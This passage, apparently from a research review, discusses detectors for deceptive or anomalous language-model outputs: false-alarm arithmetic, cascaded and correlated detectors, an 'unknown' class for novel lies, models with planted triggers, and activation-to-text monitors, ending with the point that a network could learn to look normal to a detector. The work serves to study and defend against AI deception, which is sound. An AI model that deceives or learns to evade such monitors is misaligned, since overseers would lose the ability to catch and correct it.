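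Few of the detectors described here would do even as well as this one. If the scores of normal and anomalous outputs follow bell curves with the same spread, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 catches half the anomalies when its false alarm rate is 1%. To catch 90% at that rate, it would need an AUROC of about 0.995.

The calculation applies to lie detectors too. A narrow probe might have a much lower false alarm rate on ordinary outputs, but an AUROC does not establish this, and Moustafa and colleagues leave strict limits on false alarms to future work. Choosing a cutoff is also difficult, because at the same cutoff one of their probes caught 99% of the lies in one test set and none in another.

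Keenan and colleagues suggest using two detectors in sequence: a fast one screens every output, and a slow one examines only what the first flags. Their influence method takes about 12 seconds per output on the small language model, against about 0.1 seconds for the methods based on activations. Running it on a million outputs would take about 139 days on one processor, but running it on 10,000 flagged outputs would take about 33 hours. If the second detector also catches 90% and wrongly flags 1%, and its errors are unrelated to those of the first, about 8 true flags and 100 false ones remain, which a developer could check by hand.

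That result depends on the errors being unrelated, which is hard to achieve. In the experiments of Johnston and colleagues, the scores of different detectors that used activations had correlations of 0.97 and 0.99. Detectors that measured how changes inside the network affected its answer were less closely correlated with these, but simply combining the two types did not improve the results. The influence method uses a third kind of signal, and Keenan and colleagues have not yet measured how independent it is.

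How much a false alarm matters also depends on what happens next. Johnston and colleagues have in mind a developer who uses a detector to discard suspicious examples from a network's training data, where losing 1% of the normal examples would hardly matter. But 10,000 false alarms would be intolerable if each one stopped a system that people rely on.

### Known kinds of deception and an unknown class

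Developers can combine the two approaches. A detector could have a class for normal behavior, one for each known kind of deception, and an "unknown" class for everything else, much as Sherlock's lists of faults end with an unknown mode.

In the two-number example, a developer might label a state normal if its Mahalanobis distance from (5, 5) is below 4, a known lie if its distance from (7, 3) is below 4, and unknown otherwise. If known lies vary in the same way as normal states, the state (3, 7) is 6.3 from the normal center and 12.6 from the center of the known lies, so it is labeled unknown. The probe that subtracts one number from the other would have labeled it honest.

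This arrangement keeps the informative alarm for familiar lies and still reacts to unfamiliar ones. Harmless novelty would also be classed as unknown, so most of the false alarms would be in that class. A developer could act on the known classes immediately and review only a sample of the unknown class, but with 10 anomalies in a million, a sample would probably miss them.

Several of these studies suggest parts of such a system. Moustafa and colleagues propose a set of specialist probes and a program that sends each output to the right one. That program would also need an unknown class, or it would send a new kind of lie to a probe for something else. Keenan and colleagues mention that a developer who has collected some anomalies can also lower the score of any output whose losses follow those of the anomalies. In a model with two planted triggers, their method separated the two hostile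 or odd behaviors from each other and from normal answers. Once someone has examined and understood a group of unknown cases, it could become a known class.

Johnston and colleagues measured how much a detector improves when it can see the unlabelled outputs it has to judge. On Mistral, their best such method had an average AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.82 for the Mahalanobis distance fitted only to trusted examples. On Llama, the gain was smaller, from 0.74 to 0.79. But their test data contained many anomalies. If only ten outputs in a million were anomalous, they would hardly affect the overall pattern, so a detector could learn little from them.

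### Monitors that translate internal activity into text

Researchers at Anthropic have trained Claude, the company's AI model, to translate its own internal activity into readable text, using a method they call Natural Language Autoencoders. A probe for lying gives one number, and an anomaly detector measures how unusual the activity is, but a translation could describe a problem nobody anticipated, such as a plan to tamper with a camera.

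Someone still has to decide which translations are worrying. If a program does this by searching for known kinds of misconduct, the method again depends on a list, though a list in words is probably easier to keep broad than a set of training examples. The translations can also be wrong, and a fluent sentence may be more convincing than it should be. With a million outputs, even rare errors would produce many false alarms.

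According to Anthropic, techniques that describe a model's inner workings in plain language make it easier to detect unsafe behavior and dishonest reasoning. But any of the detectors described here could become less reliable if a network learned to look normal to that detector.
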